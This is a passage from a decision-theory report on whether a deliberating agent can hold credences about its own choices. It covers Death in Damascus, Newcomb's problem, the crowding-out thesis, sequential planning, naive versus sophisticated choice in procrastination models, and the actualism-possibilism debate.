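The credence settles at 0.5, a deliberational equilibrium where both cities are worth 5 and he has no reason to revise it again. He doesn't reach this equilibrium if he revises too abruptly. With k set to 1, his credence drops from 0.7 to 0.22, which makes Aleppo look much better, and his credence keeps swinging back and forth.

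In *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, Joyce (2009) holds that information about what one is likely to do is relevant to a choice when it bears on what one's acts would cause. This allows the man to reason that he is likely to go to Aleppo and so should stay. Although he may seem to commit a version of "I am likely to do this, so I should," which Joyce regards as a fallacy, he is using his leaning as evidence of where Death will be, and that affects what each choice would cause.

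Joyce and Armendt disagree about whether the man may act before he reaches equilibrium. When p is 0.3, Aleppo is worth 6.6 and Damascus 3.4, but Aleppo looks better only because he thinks he probably won't go there. Joyce argues that he shouldn't act on these values, because they leave out his current preference for Aleppo, which he could easily take into account. Armendt replies that causal decision theory gives the right assessment at each moment, given the agent's beliefs at that moment, and that the man can rationally leave for Aleppo when p is 0.3 if further thought has a downside. They agree that at equilibrium he can simply pick a city, and Armendt recommends "just pick" as a rule of thumb for anyone who sees where the deliberation is heading.

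A similar instability limits what an agent can firmly predict about itself. *Does deliberation limit prediction?* describes Bob, who does the opposite of whatever a machine predicts he will do, and notes that Bob could take the machine's place by predicting his own actions. Any confident prediction he made would then be wrong. But a credence of 0.5 favours neither action, so he can't defy it. Likewise, the man in Death in Damascus can't remain confident that he will choose a particular city, though he can remain evenly divided.

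The equilibrium credence can differ from 0.5, and the problem may not determine what it should be. Joyce discusses a case from Andy Egan in which someone is deciding whether to shoot a king. A brain lesion makes people more likely to shoot and also makes them miss. Shooting is worth 10 if she hits and −10 if she misses, and refraining is worth 0, so the options have equal expected value when she is 50 per cent confident that she has the lesion. In Joyce's version, 70 per cent of people with the lesion shoot, as do 10 per cent of those without it. If she assumes that these rates apply to her however inclined she is to shoot, she ends up with a credence of 0.4 that she will shoot. If she assumes instead that shooting would be just as strong a sign of the lesion as it was at the start, she ends up at 0.6. Joyce prefers the first assumption but says he has no principled argument against the second.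 He also says that act credences at equilibrium are no longer straightforward predictions, because they measure how strongly the agent is drawn to each option.

Wolfgang Schwarz objected in 2021 to building decision theory around this process. He wants the theory to connect an agent's beliefs and desires with its behaviour, and not only with its beliefs about what it will do. A theorist could add a rule that the agent performs an act once it is certain that it will, but in Death in Damascus deliberation never produces that certainty. The agent could still pick an act, but the model would then leave out how it goes from being undecided to acting.

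Spohn replied that such examples belong to a theory of the process of deliberation, and that decision theory is not such a theory. This reply is less convincing here than it was for saving time. The value of each city depends on the man's credence about where Death is, which is tied to his credence about where he himself will go. If he can't have a credence about his own choice, he can't have one about Death's location either, and a causal decision theorist can't tell him the value of either city.

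### Newcomb's problem and what else is at stake

Levi accepts this consequence and counts it against the theory. The best-known dispute it affects is over Newcomb's problem. An agent can take an opaque box alone or with a transparent box that contains $1,000. A good predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone, and nothing otherwise. In *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, Huttegger (2023) supposes that the probability of finding the million is 0.9 if she takes only the opaque box and 0.1 if she takes both.

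Evidential decision theory values an act by what it is evidence for. It therefore uses the probability of the million given each act:

one box: 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

both boxes: 0.1 × 1,001,000 + 0.9 × 1,000 = 101,000

In Newcomb's problem, an evidential decision theorist takes one box. A causal decision theorist points out that the million is already there or not, so taking both boxes is better by $1,000 in either case. Unlike in Death in Damascus, the agent's credences about which act it will choose don't affect this causal ranking.

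Levi denies that this is a proper decision problem. He describes the predictor's reliability as the probability that the agent chooses one box given a one-box prediction. The evidential calculation needs the reverse, the probability of a one-box prediction given that she chooses one box. To get the second probability from the first, she needs a credence about what was predicted. Suppose people do what the predictor predicts 90 per cent of the time. If her credence in a one-box prediction is 0.5, the probability she needs is 0.9. If her credence is 0.1, the probability she needs is only 0.5. But these figures also imply an act credence, since they make her probability of taking one box 0.5 in the first case and 0.18 in the second. On the strong thesis a deliberating agent can't have these act credences, so Levi concludes that the case can't show a conflict between causal decision theory and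 its rivals.

One reply is Rabinowicz's view that conditional probabilities may be enough. The agent can start from the probability of the million given each choice, as Huttegger does, and the evidential calculation needs nothing else. The same is true in Death in Damascus, where each city has an evidential value of 0.1 × 10 = 1, whatever p is. But Rabinowicz cautions that if she also has definite probabilities for her choice given each prediction, the two sets together fix an act credence. If both sets are 0.9 and 0.1, the only consistent credence that she will take one box is 0.5. She can avoid having an act credence only by leaving some of these probabilities open.

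Levi agrees that a theory using only conditional probabilities survives, but he doesn't regard it as Jeffrey's. Rabinowicz concedes that Jeffrey's theory would need revising to do without act credences. Jeffrey eventually decided, for a different reason, that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all. He thought that the agents in them have too much evidence about how their actions are correlated with the state of the world. In *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006), Joyce answers that a deliberating agent may ignore such evidence.

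Huttegger's own paper gives act credences a larger role. It develops an argument by Ellery Eells and Jeffrey. They argue that whatever allows the predictor to forecast an agent's choice must work through her beliefs and desires. Once a reflective agent comes to know these, her choice gives her no further evidence about what is in the box, so even an evidential decision theorist would take both boxes. In Huttegger's model, she learns her beliefs and desires by deliberating. Her credence that she will take one box changes her credence about the million, which may change how she values the options and so how likely she thinks she is to choose each. Skyrms had shown that the original argument doesn't reliably make evidential and causal decision theory agree. By changing one of its assumptions, Huttegger gets them to agree more widely, except where the agent expects not to be fully effective.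 He assumes without argument that a deliberating agent can have act credences, so his result shows how useful they would be if the assumption is right.

The strong thesis also conflicts with an argument in game theory. In a correlated equilibrium, players follow a shared signal, such as a traffic light, and none of them can do better by ignoring it. In 1987 Robert Aumann argued that rational players will reach such an equilibrium if they share a common prior, meaning they start with the same probabilities for every combination of their actions. Suppose two drivers agree that one of them will go and the other will wait, and that each is equally likely to be the one who goes. Each then has a credence of 1/2 that he himself will go, which the strong thesis rules out while he is deciding. Levi concludes that common priors are impossible, and Rabinowicz says he doesn't know whether Aumann's argument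 could work without them.

Rabinowicz is less concerned about another common assumption, that the players have common knowledge that they are all rational. This assumption conflicts with the weak thesis if each player can also work out which act is rational. But he thinks that for most purposes each player need only believe that the others are rational.

### Certain but undecided

Joyce's reviewer becomes certain only when she decides, so his account is compatible with the weak thesis. Hieronymi argues against the weak thesis using what she calls happy cases, in which a person predicts that she will do what she has strong reason to do. Someone can be certain that she will take a job or marry her partner because she knows what she cares about and which reasons will persuade her. Hieronymi thinks this certainty doesn't prevent the person from making the decision, and that it would be unreasonable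 for her not to make it.

An obvious objection is that such a person is certain because she has already decided. Hieronymi concedes that this could be true in some cases, since someone who predicts her choice by going through the reasons that will persuade her may decide in the process. Hieronymi therefore looks for a case in which the certainty has another source. A woman is considering whether to adopt a child. Her best friend, who knows her well, is sure that she will, and she trusts her friend enough to be sure of it too. But the decision is complicated, and she doesn't yet see the reasons in the way her friend expects her to. As she slowly comes to see them, she doesn't need to put the prediction out of her mind, and her progress only confirms how well her friend knows her.

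We can test whether the woman has already decided to adopt by supposing that her friend takes back the prediction and admits she was only being encouraging. If the woman had decided, she would still intend to adopt. If her certainty rested on her friend's word, it would disappear and she would still have to decide. The second outcome seems perfectly possible, so her certainty can't simply be a decision.

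Another of Hieronymi's examples separates the prediction from the decision more clearly, but it is weaker evidence against the weak thesis. A man pays neuroscientists to ensure that he decides to go for a walk at 7:30 every morning. One cold morning he loses his resolve and decides to stay on the couch, but he remains confident that the scientists will change his mind. At 7:30 he thinks he might as well go, and goes. He clearly hadn't already decided to walk, because a few minutes earlier he had decided not to. But until 7:30 his decision to walk is arguably a later choice, and Levi allows predictions about those. The example counts against the weak thesis only if he is still certain as he makes the decision at 7:30. Hieronymi finds it unnatural to suppose that his confidence must vanish then, but she doesn't show that it can't.

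Levi would say that if the woman is certain she will adopt, not adopting is no longer a serious possibility for her, and so not an option. Hieronymi agrees that a decision involves two possible answers, yes and no, and that the future must in some sense be open. She thinks it is open if it depends on the decision, whether or not the person is certain how she will decide. Someone with a 30 per cent risk of a disease that nothing can prevent has nothing to decide about it, even though the outcome is uncertain. The woman does have something to decide, even though she is certain she will adopt, because the adoption will happen only because she decides on it. She can decide without seriously imagining not adopting, just as someone can settle whether twice two is four without seriously imagining that it isn't.

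This distinction answers the worry that certainty leaves her with nothing to decide. Her friend predicted that she would adopt because she would come to see good reasons for it, so if she stopped deliberating because the outcome seemed settled, she would undermine the prediction. Levi can still define an option as something the agent regards as a serious possibility, but he then needs a reason to think that an agent can choose only among options in this sense.

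The example does depend on the woman being completely certain, which a friend's word rarely justifies. If she is 95 per cent confident, only the strong thesis rules out her deliberating, and it is hard to see why trusting her friend that far should prevent it.

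## Why the thesis still allows an agent to predict its later choices

The arguments so far concern a choice an agent is making now. A planner also needs some idea of what it will choose later, and most defenders of the crowding-out thesis don't object to predicting that. Limiting the thesis to present choices is harder than it sounds, because later choices often depend on present ones.

### Levi's two stages

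Levi's *Consequentialism and sequential choice* (1991) describes an agent who chooses between A and B at stage 1. At stage 2, he chooses between 1 and 2 if he chose A, and between 3 and 4 if he chose B. In a passage that Rabinowicz quotes, Levi says that at stage 1 the agent may well have probabilities for what he will choose at stage 2 if he chooses A and if he chooses B, because he "does not regard his options at stage 2 as available to him" yet. He can predict his own choices at other times in the same way that he predicts other people's.

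The reviewer can therefore predict on Monday what she will do on Saturday, much as she would predict what a colleague will do, and set q at 0.5 based on her own record.

White (2020), in *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, explains this distinction. Suppose someone lying in bed judges that she will probably stay there. She can't sensibly treat this as a reason to get up, because if it persuaded her, staying in bed would no longer be likely and her reason would be gone. Nor can she sensibly treat it as a reason to stay, since she regards it as up to her whether the prediction comes true.

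Predicting a later choice doesn't raise this problem. White imagines someone deciding whether to phone her mother on Mother's Day, who expects that she would say something cruel if she called. This prediction counts against calling, and deciding not to call doesn't undermine it. Likewise, if the reviewer declines because q is 0.5, q is still 0.5 afterwards.

### Is a later choice already an option?

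Frederic Schick, in *Surprise, Self-Knowledge and Commonality* (2000), extended the weak thesis to options that the agent expects to face later. According to Rabinowicz, Schick's reason was that a person can agonise about a future action beforehand, so it is already an option for her. That is true of some later choices. For example, the reviewer might spend Monday evening agonising over whether to give up her Saturday.

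The weak thesis excludes only certainty, so Schick's extension would still allow a q of 0.5. It would rule out a reviewer being sure that she will write. Rabinowicz objects that an agent who plans backwards from its last choice sometimes has to count on making that choice correctly, though near-certainty would often be enough.

Extending the strong thesis would be worse, because it would rule out even the 0.5. Rabinowicz says that Spohn seems to have considered this extension in his 1978 book *Grundlagen der Entscheidungstheorie*. In 1977, Spohn discussed the remark "It's very unlikely that I shall wear my shorts outdoors next winter." He took it to mean that he was unlikely to be in a situation where wearing shorts would be best, such as a very warm day or an offer of 1,000 marks to wear them. He did not think it expressed a probability for an act.

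In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn later allowed probabilities for future acts, provided the agent derives them indirectly. The agent first estimates which decision situations it may face, each consisting of its beliefs and desires at the time, and then works out which act would be best in each. This gives no probability for the act it must choose now. After deliberating, it could add that it will take the best option with probability 1, but Spohn regards that as a trivial by-product of the decision. In *Foundations of Decision Theory and Free Will*, he says explicitly that his principle covers only actions "presently at issue".

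On this account, q is the probability that writing will seem best to the reviewer on Saturday. That works if she expects her preferences to change, but not if she expects to watch television on Saturday even though she thinks she should write. Spohn mentions weakness of will as a source of uncertainty about one's acts but sets it aside. Levi's comparison with other people is more useful here, because we often predict from a colleague's record that he will miss a deadline without supposing that missing it will seem best to him.

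Marion Ledwig (2001), in *Some Elaborations on Spohn's Principle*, holds that the principle fails for strategic thinking, in which an agent considers a sequence of choices. Ledwig (2005), in *The no probabilities for acts-principle*, argues that the principle is about acts that the agent can perform now and that extend into the future, rather than acts that it will only be able to perform later. On this reading, the principle covers a long walk that someone could begin now but not a review that she can't start until Saturday.

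### How a credence in a later act fixes one in a present act

Even if the thesis is only about present options, it has consequences for later choices. Suppose the reviewer thinks she will probably work on Saturday if she accepts the invitation, and probably won't if she declines. Let A be her accepting and E her working on Saturday, with P(E|A) = 0.8 and P(E|not A) = 0.2. Her overall credence that she will work is the average of these two figures, weighted by how likely she is to accept:

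P(E) = P(E|A) × P(A) + P(E|not A) × (1 − P(A))

Solving for P(A) gives a formula that both Spohn and Rabinowicz use:

P(A) = [P(E) − P(E|not A)] / [P(E|A) − P(E|not A)]

If her credence that she will work on Saturday is 0.5, then

P(A) = (0.5 − 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.5

So she has a credence of 0.5 that she will accept, which the strong thesis rules out while she is deciding. She must therefore also give up her credence about Saturday, even though she will make that choice later. A vaguer estimate doesn't help much. If she puts the chance of working between 0.5 and 0.6, the formula gives a chance of accepting between 0.5 and about 0.67. Only the full range from 0.2 to 0.8 places no limit on her chance of accepting.

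The formula doesn't apply when P(E|A) and P(E|not A) are equal, because it would then divide by zero. The reviewer can keep her credence that she will order red wine next month, since that credence is the same whether or not she accepts the invitation. Rabinowicz stresses that many later acts are independent of the agent's present options in this way. But a planner cares most about the later acts that its present choice affects, and the thesis rules out overall credences about those acts.

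An agent's credences about a present choice and a later one can be linked even if the present choice does not cause the later one. Hájek imagines choosing between pizza and Chinese food on a Tuesday. He believes that he will choose the same way next Tuesday because his reasons will be the same. If A is his having pizza tonight and E is his having it next week, P(E|A) is 1 and P(E|not A) is 0, so his credence in E equals his credence in A. Under the strong thesis, he has neither credence while he decides about tonight. An agent with settled habits would lose its credences about a whole series of future choices each time it faced one of them.

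Liu and Price accept that credal gaps spread in this way but don't find it strange. If Miss Marple is reconsidering whether the butler did it, and believes he will strike again if he did, then her view about whether there will be another murder is also suspended. This is plausible when the deliberation lasts an afternoon. It is harder to accept when someone takes six months to decide whether to move abroad, because on this view she has no credence during that whole time about where she will be shopping next year.

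### Conditional forecasts are enough for choosing

The figures 0.8 and 0.2 are conditional self-predictions, which the thesis allows. Levi also permits predictions in this conditional form, about what the agent will choose at stage 2 if he chooses A or if he chooses B.

This is all the reviewer needs to compare 10q with 6. But she must leave open how strongly working on Saturday would indicate that she had accepted, because, as in Newcomb's problem, definite probabilities in both directions would fix her act credence.

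The credences that the strong thesis excludes change as the week goes on. Suppose she accepts on Monday and considers on Wednesday whether to bet a friend that she will deliver, which would raise her chance of writing from 0.5 to 0.9:

| Day | What she is deciding | What she can't have a credence in | Forecast of her own acts that she can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | Whether to accept | Accepting, or writing overall | 0.5 that she will write if she accepts |
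| Tuesday | Nothing about the review | Nothing about the review | 0.5 that she will write |
| Wednesday | Whether to make the bet | Making the bet, or writing overall | 0.9 that she will write with the bet, 0.5 without it |
| Saturday | Whether to write | Writing | None needed |

Her overall credence that she will write disappears on Monday, returns on Tuesday and disappears again on Wednesday. Hájek objects to credences coming and going like this, but the agent always has the probabilities she needs for her current decision. In particular, the thesis doesn't prevent precommitment, because the value of the bet depends only on the two conditional forecasts.

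She would need the overall credence if someone else wanted it from her. An editor who wants to know on Monday morning whether to expect a review can't plan around "0.5 if I accept".

### The bet that the agent forgets

The betting argument against act credences may rule out even the forecasts in the table. Rabinowicz objected that a bet on a later act would also change the agent's credence that it will perform the act, and he makes the same point with the formula. Suppose that on Tuesday someone offers the reviewer a bet that pays a large prize if she writes on Saturday. Her probability of writing is 0.9 if she takes the bet and 0.5 if she refuses. A credence of 0.7 that she will write then implies a credence of 0.5 that she will take the bet. Taking the bet is a present option, so the strong thesis forbids that credence, and the offer alone would leave her without a forecast for Saturday.

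The defender replied that the agent might forget the bet as soon as she made it. The bet would stay in force, but she would learn of it again only after Saturday. If she would pay up to 50 for such a bet that returns 100, her credence that she will write is 0.5.

This arrangement is artificial, but Rabinowicz points out on the defender's behalf that ordinary bets need idealising too. An offer to bet on a horse may make us suspect that the bookmaker knows something we don't, and we ignore that suspicion when we equate credences with betting rates.

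If the same device could also measure credences about present acts, the betting argument would fail altogether. The defender answered that it can't, because the agent bets and chooses at the same moment and so has no time to forget the bet.

That answer works only for a choice made in an instant. If the reviewer thinks about the invitation for an hour, she could make the bet in the first minute, forget it in the next and decide at the end. Her price would then measure her credence about the outcome of a deliberation she had already begun. At best, the device protects the thesis for the moment of choice, which is much less than Spohn and Levi claimed.

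Levi's own betting argument is harder to extend to later acts, because it depends on the agent choosing the bet and the act together, which gives four options. On Tuesday the reviewer can only take the bet or refuse it, because she can't yet write. Levi says that when a person has no present control over an act, how she evaluates a bet on it depends on how likely she thinks the act is. This explains why he sees no conflict between his argument and predictions of later choices. However, the bet could still give her a motive on Saturday unless she forgot it.

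### Choosing a whole strategy or one step at a time

Decision theorists describe a series of choices in two ways. In extensive form, the agent meets the choices one at a time. In normal form, it chooses a strategy at the start that specifies what to do at every choice point. On Monday the reviewer has two options in extensive form, to accept or to decline. In normal form she has three: decline, accept and write, or accept and not write.

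Theorists often treat normal and extensive form as equivalent, but Levi claims that the crowding-out thesis rules this out. In normal form, writing is part of the reviewer's present choice, so a credence that she will write plays no role. She picks "accept and write" because it is worth 10. In extensive form, writing is a later choice that she can forecast. If her credence q that she will write is 0.5, accepting is worth only 5, so she should decline.

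Levi's view of options supports the second description. He holds that something is an option only if the agent is certain that she will carry it out if she chooses it. Since q is 0.5, the reviewer isn't certain that she would carry out the strategy of accepting and writing, so that strategy isn't an option for her on Monday.

Levi is arguing against the economist Peter Hammond, who used the equivalence to argue that a rational agent must be able to rank all its options in one complete order. Levi thinks that conflicting values and indeterminate probabilities can make it rational not to have such a ranking. Hammond's argument for the ranking fails if the equivalence does.

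In the reviewer's case, however, the equivalence fails whether or not the thesis is true. Someone who agrees with Hájek that the reviewer can be 70 per cent confident of accepting will still value accepting at 10 on one description and 5 on the other. The values differ because she can't write on Monday and may not write on Saturday. If q were 1, accepting would be worth 10 on both descriptions.

Schwarz has terms for part of this difference. A plan is rationally choosable if an agent whose options were whole plans could rationally choose it. It is rationally implementable if the agent could rationally follow it at each choice point. "Accept and write" is choosable, and it is also implementable if writing on Saturday would be rational. But the reviewer might still not write, and only q reflects that possibility.

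The planning programs described at the start of the report, which search for the best sequence of actions, choose in normal form. Spohn calls this method naive. He says it would be rational if the agent were forced to fix a whole course of action at once, but that it usually isn't. A machine that runs a stored sequence to the end without choosing again is in that unusual position, and only such a machine can treat the sequence as a single option.

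A designer who describes the plan differently doesn't remove the chance that the machine will choose something else. Spohn noted in 1977 that walking somewhere can count as one act in a model that ignores the individual steps, but not in a model that includes them. He later observed that a theorist can always redraw a decision tree with longer steps, so that a whole course of action becomes a single choice. Spohn calls this "only a formal trick" and concedes that it may look illegitimate, because the theorist must first study the detailed tree to see which redrawing would help. Merging "accept" and "write" into one step raises the calculated value of accepting from 5 to 10 without making the reviewer any more likely to write.

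The thesis therefore restricts planning much less than its slogan suggests. While a planner is choosing its first step, the strong thesis rules out a credence that it will take that step, and overall credences about later acts that depend on that step. The planner can still forecast what it would do after each possible first step, and it needs those forecasts to compare the steps. But the thesis doesn't require the planner to make them. It also doesn't answer a different objection White considers, that someone who declines because she predicts she won't write is evading responsibility for a choice that is still hers.

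## The view that a planner must forecast its later choices

The crowding-out thesis allows an agent to forecast its later choices but gives no reason to do so. Economists who study changing preferences have long had one, which is that an agent that ignores what it will choose later adopts plans it then abandons, and often ends up worse off than if it had started with a more modest plan.

### Why the best plan may not be available

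Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, imagines a man deciding how to spread a fixed stock of consumption over time. The man picks the plan that looks best today but is free to reconsider it later. Strotz asks whether the man will stick to the plan if he learns nothing new and everything turns out as he expected.

In general the man won't keep to his plan, because people discount the future, giving less weight to satisfactions that are further away. In 1956 he may care almost equally about 1957 and 1958 and plan to consume the same amount in each. When 1957 arrives, he gives it much more weight than 1958, so he spends more than he planned. Strotz shows that the man will confirm his original plan only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that the importance of 1957 relative to 1958 is the same in 1957 as it was in 1956.

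A man who understands this about himself might precommit, and Strotz thinks he would always prefer to if he faced no uncertainty. If he can't precommit, he can look for "the best plan among those that he will actually follow". Strotz called this consistent planning, and decision theorists now call it sophisticated choice.

The argument for forecasting later choices is that a person's future disobedience to his plan limits him just as his budget does. Someone with $100 can't choose to spend $150, however good the purchases would be, and someone who would abandon a plan halfway can't get its benefits by adopting it. The argument doesn't depend on whether his present or his later preferences are right. Strotz compares the planner to the eldest of several brothers, who controls the income from an estate until he dies and the next brother takes over. The eldest would plan badly if he ignored what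 the next brother will do with the money.

Peter Hammond gave a well-known example in *Changing Tastes and Coherent Dynamic Choice* (1976). Someone is considering whether to try an addictive drug. He would most like to take it for a while and then stop, and he would rather never start than become an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer to continue. A naive chooser starts, intending to stop, and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated chooser never starts.

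A sophisticated chooser can find the best available plan by backward induction:

1. Go to the last choice and work out what the agent will choose there, using the preferences it will have then.
2. Rule out the other options at that point, however attractive they look now.
3. Move back one choice. Value each option by what it will lead to, given the later choices already worked out, and again use the preferences the agent will have at that point.
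4. Repeat until you reach the present choice.

If the reviewer is sure that she will prefer television on Saturday, she rules out writing the review. Accepting is then worth 0, so she declines and gets 6. If she is unsure, accepting is worth 10q, as before.

### A task that gets more costly each week

O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), apply this reasoning to procrastination. A person has to write a report on one of the next four Saturdays and will miss that day's film. The films get better each week, so she loses 3, 5, 8 or 13 units of enjoyment, depending on the Saturday she chooses. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whenever she writes it, so it doesn't affect the comparison. She has a present bias, so she gives extra weight to whatever happens now. She counts a loss today in full and halves every future loss.

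A naive agent with this bias assumes that she will carry out whichever plan looks best today:

| Week | Cost of writing now | Cost of writing later, as she sees it now | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.5 in week 2, 4 in week 3, 6.5 in week 4 | Waits, planning to write in week 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 in week 3, 6.5 in week 4 | Waits, planning to write in week 3 |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5 in week 4 | Waits |
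| 4 | 13 | None left | Writes and pays 13 |

A sophisticated agent has the same bias but starts from the last week and works back:

| Week | Cost of writing now | Cost of waiting, as she will see it then | What she will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13 | Waiting is impossible | Write |
| 3 | 8 | 6.5, since she would write in week 4 | Wait |
| 2 | 5 | 6.5, since she would wait again in week 3 | Write |
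| 1 | 3 | 2.5, since she will write in week 2 | Wait |

The sophisticated agent waits in week 1 and writes in week 2, losing 5. The naive agent would also lose 5 by writing in week 2, but she compares this with a loss of 4 because she thinks she will write in week 3, so she waits. The sophisticated agent knows she won't write in week 3, so she compares 5 with 6.5 and writes. Someone without the bias would write in week 1 and lose only 3, so sophistication limits the harm from the bias but doesn't remove the bias.

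*Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of lecture slides on this model, treats the problem as a game between the person's successive selves. A strategy lists a choice for every week, and the sophisticated agent's strategy is wait, write, wait, write. She never faces the third choice, because she writes the report in week 2. But she writes it then only because she forecasts that she would wait in week 3 if it were still unwritten.

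Even a slight bias can make a naive agent delay a task until it is much more costly. Suppose the cost of a task rises by 5 per cent a week for 20 weeks, and the agent discounts any future cost by 10 per cent. Waiting one more week always looks attractive, because 0.9 × 1.05 is 0.945, so the naive agent waits until the deadline, when the cost is 1.05²⁰, or about 2.65, times the original. A sophisticated agent knows how long she would really wait. She will tolerate a delay of two weeks, since 0.9 × 1.05² is 0.99, but not three, since 0.9 × 1.05³ is 1.04. She acts in the third week, when the cost is about 10 per cent above the original. O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that when a single task has immediate costs, a sophisticated agent never does worse than a naive one if all weeks are weighted equally.

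### Actualism and possibilism

Moral philosophers have the same dispute about what a person ought to do. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter, who made Professor Procrastinate famous in 1986, defend actualism, the view that the value of an option is the value of what would happen if the agent took it, including what she would do later. On this view, the professor ought to decline the review because she would not write it if she accepted. Possibilists hold that she ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best series of acts she can perform. The two sides can agree about what she can do and what she would do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they disagree about which of the acts she can perform are relevant options.

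The main possibilist objection is that actualism excuses people because of their own faults. A lazy professor, for example, doesn't have to take on the review that a conscientious one would. The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher. Suppose a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, although he could easily kill nobody on either day. Actualism seems to imply that he ought to kill one person today.

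Actualists reply that ignoring what people will do is worse. Accepting is part of both the best and the worst series of acts open to the professor, and if she accepted, the worst would follow. Even if the student's whole career depended on the review, a possibilist would have to say that the professor ought to accept. An adviser who knew her well would tell her to decline, and it is hard to see why she should ignore facts that her adviser ought to consider. Possibilists answer that good advice can be false. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on his turning right, we should tell him to turn left.

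Actualists can also say that the professor's obligation to decline on Monday doesn't excuse her from writing on Saturday. In Goldman's *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection* (1976), one of the first statements of actualism, obligations hold at particular times. A teacher promises to bring her students a list on Wednesday but doesn't prepare it on Tuesday night. By Wednesday she can't bring it, but on Tuesday she was obliged to bring it the next day. Similarly, the professor may be obliged to decline on Monday and, if she accepts anyway, obliged to write on Saturday. Timmerman and Swenson say in *How to Be an Actualist and Blame People* that the debate has largely neglected the further question of whether she also deserves blame for being unreliable.

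Possibilism can also be lenient. Andy can give money to charity tomorrow whether he spends tonight playing video games or reading a philosopher who argues for giving, but he is selfish enough that he will give only if he reads. Possibilism permits him to play, because playing tonight and giving tomorrow is one of the best series of actions he can perform, while actualism requires him to read. A forecast of his later choice therefore gives him a reason to change that choice as well as to plan around it.

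Jackson and Pargetter say that the professor ought to decline, but also that she ought to accept and write, since that is the best of the longer courses of action open to her. She can't do both. They answer that if she did accept and write, she would have had no obligation to decline, because it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write after accepting. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) points out that this answer fails once we replace certainty with probability. If q is 0.1, accepting is worth only 1. Even if she accepts and then writes, q was still 0.1 on Monday, so accepting was still a bad bet. The paper concludes that she simply ought to decline, because she can choose only a single act, not a whole sequence.

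That conclusion does not follow if a person can sometimes ensure a later act by deciding on it now. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, describe a series of acts as securable if the agent could now form an intention that would lead her to perform the whole series. Accepting and writing the review is securable if a firm resolution on Monday would lead the reviewer to write it, but not if she would watch television whatever she resolved. So she should ask what she would do if she accepted with the firmest plan she can form, and her record of casual promises may be a poor guide to that. Defenders of resolute choice think people carry out such plans more often than a sophisticated chooser assumes.

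The two sides disagree less about planning than they appear to. Many possibilists grant that the professor has a conditional obligation to decline, given that she wouldn't write. Timmerman and Cohen defend a hybrid view that keeps the possibilist's moral obligation but adds a practical "ought" that takes foreseeable failures into account. A planner needs this practical "ought" to choose its next step. The case for it is clearest where morality isn't involved. A man who is afraid of flying will waste his money if he buys a plane ticket and then doesn't board. Some possibilists would still say he ought to buy it, since boarding is under his control, but this is hard to accept as advice about how to spend his money.

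### When a forecast becomes an excuse

But some uses of self-prediction are plainly wrong. White accepts that a person may avoid phoning her mother because she expects to say something cruel, and also gives the example of Pierre. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret and expects him to keep it. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, while he can gain from it. His reasoning resembles backward induction, but he is using the forecast to excuse a betrayal.

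In *Rules, Rights, and Hedges*, Schwenkler and Bierson explain the difference using a distinction from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Some considerations are good or bad results of an act, such as a mother's hurt feelings. Others, such as rules and promises, limit which acts a person may consider at all. A chess player who has already moved her king can't castle, even though castling would save her queen. On their account, Pierre goes wrong by treating the betrayal as a bad result that will happen anyway and that he may as well time to his advantage.

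Before the reviewer accepts, she may decline because a missing review would be bad for the student. Once she accepts, she has given her word, so she can't reason on Thursday that she will probably miss the deadline anyway and may as well go away for the weekend. She may still use that forecast to warn the student or find a replacement. Backward induction doesn't determine which options are open, so it gives sensible advice only if someone has already decided that.

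### When foresight makes an agent give in earlier

O'Donoghue and Rabin's second example reverses the first. The person now has a coupon for one film, and the films on the four Saturdays are worth 3, 5, 8 and 13 to her. She enjoys the film when she sees it, and she again values anything in the future at half its worth.

The naive agent skips the first two films, because half of 13 is 6.5, which is more than 3 or 5. In week 3 she takes the 8, because it is more than 6.5. The sophisticated agent foresees that she would take the 8 in week 3. In week 2 she would therefore compare 5 now with half of 8, which is 4, and take the 5. Knowing this, in week 1 she compares 3 now with half of 5, which is 2.5, and takes the 3. She gets the worst film because she correctly predicts that she wouldn't wait for the 8 or the 13.

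She can even choose something that is worse in every respect than another course open to her. Suppose that an activity has an immediate reward and a delayed cost:

| Period | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 8 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

Acting in period 3 is better than acting in period 1. But in period 2 she would value acting at 5 − 4 = 1 and waiting at only 0.5, so she would act. Seen from period 1, acting in period 2 is worth half of 5 − 8, or −1.5. Acting immediately is worth −0.5, so she does that, taking a loss of 1 with no gain, to stop herself from acting in period 2.

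The problem in both examples is her lack of control over her later choices, not her forecasts. When she has some means of control, foresight can help again. Suppose she has to use two coupons in three weeks, on films worth 6, 11 and 21. If she uses one in week 1, she will use the other in week 2, because 11 is more than half of 21. If she skips week 1, she has to go in both remaining weeks. She foresees this and waits, so she sees films worth 32 in total. The naive agent goes in week 1, expecting to save the second coupon for the best film, but uses it in week 2 and gets only 17. O'Donoghue and Rabin conclude that when a person has to do something more than once, there is no general rule for whether sophistication makes her act sooner or later.

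### Ties and uncertainty

Backward induction also requires a single predicted action at each later choice, and a tie leaves more than one. If the reviewer will be indifferent on Saturday between writing and watching television, accepting could be worth 10 or 0, depending on which the reviewer does. O'Donoghue and Rabin avoid the problem by assuming that an indifferent person does the task.

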